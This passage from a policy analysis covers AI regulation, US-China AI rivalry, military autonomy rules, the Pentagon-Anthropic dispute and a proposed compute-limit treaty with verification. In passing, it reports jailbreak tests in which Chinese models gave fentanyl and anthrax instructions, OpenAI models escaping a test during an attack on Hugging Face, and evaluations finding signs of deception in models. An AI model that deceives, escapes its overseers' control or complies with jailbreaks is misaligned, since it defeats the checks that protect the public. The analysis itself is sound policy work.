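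Industry influence explains more of what the laws contain. In July 2025, legislators amended California's SB 53 to require developers to hire outside evaluators, but they removed the requirement before passing the bill. New York's bill lost a similar requirement after fierce opposition. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of California's law to lobbying by the technology industry. CSIS finds that across the states, the heaviest proposals tend to fail, while those close to what companies already do tend to become law. Companies also have influence without lobbyists. Venture capital for the AI industry in California reached 366 billion dollars in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

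The industry has also lost, both in the Senate's 99 to 1 vote and in Connecticut, where the governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 after the trade group CCIA asked him to veto it. The industry is also divided. Anthropic supported the California, New York and Illinois laws, and OpenAI endorsed the framework they share. That support may have helped the laws pass, though large companies can bear the cost of compliance more easily than small ones.

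The White House has cited fear of losing to China as a reason for deregulation throughout Trump's second term, but its actions only partly fit that reason. In December 2025, the same month as the order against state laws, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its advanced H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Supporters of such sales argue that they keep China dependent on American technology. But a government whose priority was beating China would more likely have withheld the chips and left California's reporting rules alone, since those rules place little burden on the laboratories. Fear of China also does not explain Europe's delay, which mainly concerns uses such as hiring and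 credit.

Of the three explanations, industry influence fits the most cases, and low public attention probably made that influence easier to exert. Rivalry gave opponents of regulation a respectable argument, but politicians could disregard it and survive politically. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose bill the White House killed, beat a sitting state senator in a primary four months later by 69.5 to 30.5 percent. Many things affect a primary, but his quarrel with Washington over AI evidently did not ruin his career.

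### Rules on paper and practice in laboratories

People who argue that American laboratories are safer often cite two figures. Anthropic states in its 2026 paper that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and that none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Anthropic also cites a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards, and found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American reference models.

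The count of 3 in 13 measures only how many companies publish test results. Chinese companies must test their services to get official approval, and a company may give the results to a regulator without publishing them. Anthropic gives no matching count for America, and the thirteenth-ranked laboratory there might not publish much either. But the lack of publication still matters to a foreign government, even if the tests took place, because it cannot rely on results it never sees.

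The gap between 94 and 8 percent is too large to dismiss, although Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and CAISI belongs to a government that promotes American AI. Other evidence is consistent with it. China Media Project found that one of DeepSeek's own technical papers reported a jailbreak rate up to three times that of comparable models. DeepSeek says that a separate "risk control system" solves the problem in its own service. But when China Media Project's staff tried a simple trick on DeepSeek's website, where that system was presumably running, they obtained accurate instructions for making fentanyl and anthrax. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gave similar answers. OpenAI had closed that loophole long before, and terminated the testers' accounts after a single such request. These were informal trials with a handful of prompts, so they confirm that the weakness exists but give little indication of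 how large it is.

Newer results are less complete. Anthropic cites an independent assessment from April 2026 in which Kimi K2.5, a model from China's Moonshot, failed to refuse dangerous weapons requests far more often than American frontier models.

Chinese institutions have an answer to some of this. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 language models for seven kinds of severe risk. It reported biological and chemical risks in most of them and signs of deception in several, much as American developers had reported about their own models. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, had signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. An opinion article in *Nature* argued that China leads the world in AI governance and that other countries should join the international AI organisation it has proposed. Partly in reply, China Media Project asked why a country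 with so many AI rules trails one with so few on such a basic safeguard.

One reason may be that the Chinese rules reward companies for controlling political content. Another may be that Chinese laboratories release many models openly, and anyone who downloads a model can strip out its safeguards. Neither reason shows that American democracy produced the better safeguards. No American law required safety evaluations of frontier models for most of 2025, after Trump revoked Biden's order and before SB 53 took effect. The pressure on American companies may have come from reporters, customers, possible lawsuits or their own staff, all easier to find in an open society. It may equally have come from the companies having more money and more to lose. Comparing Chinese open models with open models from France or the United States would help separate these explanations.

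Safety also involves more than refusing malicious users. In the attack on Hugging Face, no human user directed OpenAI's models to do harm. The company had safeguards against misuse and had published evaluations, but its models still escaped from a test that Bonta says it ran without proper oversight. The CAISI figures do not measure how well a laboratory controls its own systems, so they cannot show whether Chinese companies are better or worse at it.

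## Military AI and agreements between rivals

Domestic AI rules hardly apply to armed forces. The EU's AI Act exempts military uses, and most of China's rules cover only services offered to the public. What soldiers may do with AI depends mainly on their own ministries' policies and a series of international statements.

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not forbid weapons that choose and attack targets on their own, but senior officials must review and approve most of these before development and again before use. The deputy secretary of defense can waive that review if there is an urgent military need.

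| Commitment | Who accepted it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, 2012, revised 2023 | US Department of Defense | Binds its staff, but the department can change it |
| Call to action, summit in The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 states, including the United States and China | None |
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, 2023 | The United States and more than 50 others, without China or Russia | None |
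| Blueprint for action, summit in Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 states, including the United States but not China | None |
| US-China statement on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping | None |
| Declaration, summit in A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 states attending, without the United States or China | None |

The Political Declaration asks states to test military AI, use it in line with international law, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. In the 2024 statement, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government is known to have wanted to give that decision to a machine, so the agreement probably required no change from either.

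The United States and China have both since backed away from legally nonbinding promises. The United States endorsed the documents from The Hague and Seoul under Joe Biden but refused to endorse the one from A Coruña under Donald Trump. China, led by Xi Jinping throughout, endorsed the document from The Hague but refused to endorse the other two.

### How states vote on autonomous weapons

On 29 October 2026 the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reports 163 votes in favour, 5 against and 9 abstentions, and names eight of the states that did not support it. The table compares their votes with those they cast on the committee's first resolution on the subject, in 2023, as recorded in the United Nations'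 *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*.

| State | Regime type | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Democracy | For | Against |
| Israel | Democracy | Abstained | Against |
| Russia | Authoritarian | Against | Against |
| Belarus | Authoritarian | Against | Against |
| North Korea | Personalist dictatorship | Abstained | Against |
| China | One-party state | Abstained | Abstained |
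| Iran | Authoritarian | Abstained | Abstained |
| Saudi Arabia | Monarchy | Abstained | Abstained |

Two of the five opponents are democracies, which is close to democracies' share of all states. Since only 14 states voted no or abstained, most democracies and most dictatorships must have voted yes.

The United States changed its vote after a new president took office, but the resolutions were also different. The 2023 text asked the secretary-general to collect states' views, while the 2026 text called for negotiations. Biden's officials had preferred a non-binding code of conduct to a treaty, so they might not have supported the later text either.

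Democracies with advanced forces split in the vote. France has nuclear weapons and a large arms industry, but a week before the vote it joined about 50 states in saying that human control over the use of force was urgent. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* lists France, Germany and Italy among the countries that wanted a strict timetable for negotiating binding rules.

France voted differently when the subject was nuclear weapons. In 2025 the committee voted 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, to pass Mexico's resolution on the risks of building AI into the systems that command them. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States. Six of the world's nine nuclear-armed states voted no, and four of those six are democracies. Three of the opponents,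 the United States, Britain and France, had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Governments, including elected ones, seem to resist limits on weapons they already have or expect to have soon. This fits what Tobias Risse found about nuclear-armed states in earlier UN votes.

### Two more years of talks in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty whose 128 members can add binding protocols on particular weapons. They decide by consensus, so a single member can block a proposal that all the others support. Its members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide whether to start negotiating a protocol on autonomous weapons.

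Russia held up the opening session of UN talks on killer robots by demanding that observers speak only at the end, and no other state backed the demand. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Seven democracies, none of which has nuclear weapons, formally proposed a treaty: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama.

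Early on 21 November, the members agreed to a compromise. A group of government experts will have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The United States had asked for five years and a non-binding result, according to The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*. It conceded on the timing but has not had to accept a binding treaty.

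China took a vaguer position. According to Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations, China says it favours a binding instrument once conditions have matured. It can hold that position indefinitely without accepting any limit.

Ukraine was among the states that supported a binding protocol or would accept one, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), which cites The Guardian. This is surprising because Ukraine's arms industry is trying to build swarms of autonomous drones. But Ukraine was a party to the landmine ban when it accepted American mines, so its current position is a poor guide to what it would do if autonomous drones began to decide battles.

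The treaty's supporters could negotiate among themselves, as governments that supported a landmine ban did in 1996. They would get clearer rules sooner, but the United States, Russia and Israel would probably not take part.

### What voters think when a rival has the weapon

Campaigners have argued that public revulsion could make autonomous weapons unlawful, because a provision of the laws of war refers to the public conscience. In a late 2020 Ipsos survey for the campaign Stop Killer Robots, slightly more than half of respondents in both the United States and China opposed using such weapons.

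Michael Horowitz suspected that these answers depended on the questions' lack of context. For *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), he ran two survey experiments with Americans. Respondents became significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. They were also much more willing to use the weapons when doing so would protect American troops.

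In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and colleagues examined why people oppose autonomous weapons. They varied how accurate the weapons were and who would be responsible for mistakes, among other things. Americans' attitudes depended heavily on whether they believed autonomous weapons made more errors than weapons under human control. The study found only limited evidence that people also objected on grounds of human dignity. If these findings are right, opposition could fade as the weapons become more accurate.

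These experiments used imaginary situations and only American respondents, so they can't show whether Chinese opinion responds in the same way. But they cast doubt on the idea that voters restrain military technology, because a government that wants the weapon can publicise a rival's programme to build support. They also suggest that an agreement could sustain itself if each side could see the other complying, since the public would then have less reason to want the weapon.

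### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The most prominent American fight over military limits on AI in 2026 was between the Pentagon and one of its suppliers, Anthropic, which objected to the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In February, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to give way, Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused the company of endangering national security and designated it a supply chain risk.

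The government had relied on two rules, and the courts reached opposite results on them. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled for Anthropic. She found a desire "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. She saw no articulable reason to think the company would sabotage its model.

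A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear the company would alter Claude to block work that the Pentagon considered necessary and allowed by the contract. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, though other agencies may still use it.

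Neither ruling settled how much autonomy weapons should have, because the cases concerned procurement law and the company's rights. Congress has done more to require reports than to set limits. The Pentagon must report any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days, and must report each year on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills intended to preserve human judgment and accountability in military AI. Neither bill had passed by late November, according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026).

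Foreign governments can learn a lot from this dispute about what the Pentagon wants from AI. They could hardly learn as much about what China's military wants, because a Chinese company is very unlikely to sue the army and win. But no American statute requires a person to approve an autonomous weapon's attack. The limits in this case came from one company, which the Pentagon could replace.

### A lead or a joint halt

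Governments could also restrict how capable AI becomes, whoever uses it. Under Anthropic's 2026 policy paper and Amodei's earlier "entente" strategy, democracies would first secure a lead by denying China advanced chips, then negotiate from strength. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that studies the risk of losing control of AI, propose that the United States and China jointly stop the race to build more capable AI.

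The lead strategy requires democracies to trust China very little at first. Customs officers and spies need to confirm that chips are not leaking out, which doesn't depend on any Chinese promise. But China would have to trust the leading states a great deal, because it would be accepting terms from states that could use their advantage to weaken it permanently. An agreement that preserved the gap would need to give Beijing a way to see how those states were using their lead, and the strategy so far offers little of this. Timing is also difficult, because a country has little reason to admit inspectors while it is far ahead and has lost its bargaining power once its lead is gone.

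*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's plan to postpone, possibly for decades, AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. Scher and colleagues think that building such AI with anything like present methods could lead to human extinction. They estimate that an American pause alone might last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

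Under their agreement, the United States and China would form an executive council, bring in as many other states as possible, and put pressure on those that refused. The limits depend on how many calculations a company uses to train a model:

- Above 10^24, training is forbidden.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, it needs approval and monitoring.
- Below 10^22, it is free.

These limits are strict. The ban starts at 10^24 training operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law for the largest models. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so companies could not train another model with that much computation, though they could keep running existing ones. The agreement would also forbid research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect.

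Scher and colleagues assume that the two governments distrust each other, and their plan lets each check the other independently. They admit that the plan has drawbacks an American president would find hard to defend. It would give up the country's lead in AI and hurt its industry, and inspections could leak secrets. It would also create some ways for authoritarian power to grow, though they think it would create fewer than the present race does. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

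### What inspectors would have to find

A training limit may be verifiable because advanced models need large numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Under the MIRI plan, governments would find the existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and monitor how owners use them.

A rough calculation shows how precisely inspectors would have to count chips. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 calculations a second, and training might use 40 percent of that capacity. Reaching a limit of 10^24 calculations would then take about 29,000 chip-days. If a country had a million such chips and inspectors lost track of 0.1 percent, the missing 1,000 could exceed the limit after about a month. If the limit were 10^26, they would need nearly eight years.

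A lower limit leaves a wider margin of safety if everyone obeys it, but it is much easier to break in secret. This helps explain why the plan would gather existing chips into monitored facilities as well as watch the biggest data centres. The monitors might also learn about commercial and military work, which is the usual trade-off in inspections.

Nobody can count forbidden research in the same way, so the plan relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers to detect it. Whistleblowers would be safer in the United States than in China, except perhaps on secret military projects.

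Limits on autonomy in weapons would be even harder to check. A drone that waits for a person's approval may look identical to one that does not, and a software update can turn one into the other. Outsiders disagree about whether fully autonomous weapons have already been used. The Times of Israel wrote in November that Russia had reportedly used fully autonomous drones in Ukraine, while experts cited by IBTimes UK the same month said there was no evidence yet of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use.

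### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Both governments said the next exchange would take place in November.

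The incident channel could be useful even if neither side trusts the other, because both would want to know whether an attack on a hospital or power grid was deliberate. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each country would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree which incidents to report to each other. California already requires companies to report such incidents to the state, but a federal requirement would probably need a new law or order.

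On 10 November or shortly before, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the US and China were setting up the channel and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent announced a much larger result, saying both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

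The Chinese account is more cautious. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control, but does not mention military decisions or an agreement about them. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that, more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

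Even as Bessent describes it, the promise is easy to keep. A general who orders an attack by a thousand autonomous drones meets the requirement that a human be involved in launching it, even if no human approves each killing. Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command seven weeks earlier, and nothing in Bessent's account would prevent it. Still, the idea that humans should control the gravest military decisions has survived a change of party in Washington. Trump appears to have extended what Biden said about nuclear weapons to other major operations.

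### Which side would break a larger agreement

Americans who doubt that China would keep an AI treaty can point to a 2015 agreement on hacking. In September of that year, Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would use hacking to steal commercial secrets for its companies. The security firm FireEye reported in 2016 that Chinese intrusions had fallen sharply, but the decline had begun about a year before the agreement. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement, which China denied. Because the agreement had no inspectors, it is better evidence of how China would treat another promise without inspection than of how it would treat a treaty that monitored chips.

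Few colleagues could hold Xi to a promise, which adds to the doubt about Chinese compliance. He could also end a Chinese AI project faster than an American president could end an American one, because no court or legislature would delay him. China could therefore adopt or abandon restrictions quickly.

Beijing also has reasons to hesitate. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced AI chips, and the new rule took effect on the day the leaders met. Trump told other leaders at the summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, then told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate rules. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, the economist Guo Shan says that Chinese officials see an internal fight in Washington and don't know whom they can talk to. She also thinks Trump can deliver less of what he promises now that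 Democrats have won both chambers of Congress. Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things", but that assurance depends on both men staying in power, so it offers little to a government planning for 2030.

The United States and China would need different protections under an agreement like MIRI's. The United States would worry most about chips China had hidden, and thorough inspections would reduce that risk. China would worry more about the United States openly leaving, which inspections can't prevent. If the agreement collapsed and the United States still had more and better chips, it could resume training and pull ahead. Monitored sites could release their chips slowly after a notice of withdrawal, or both countries could keep some of their chips in a third country, so that leaving brought no immediate advantage.
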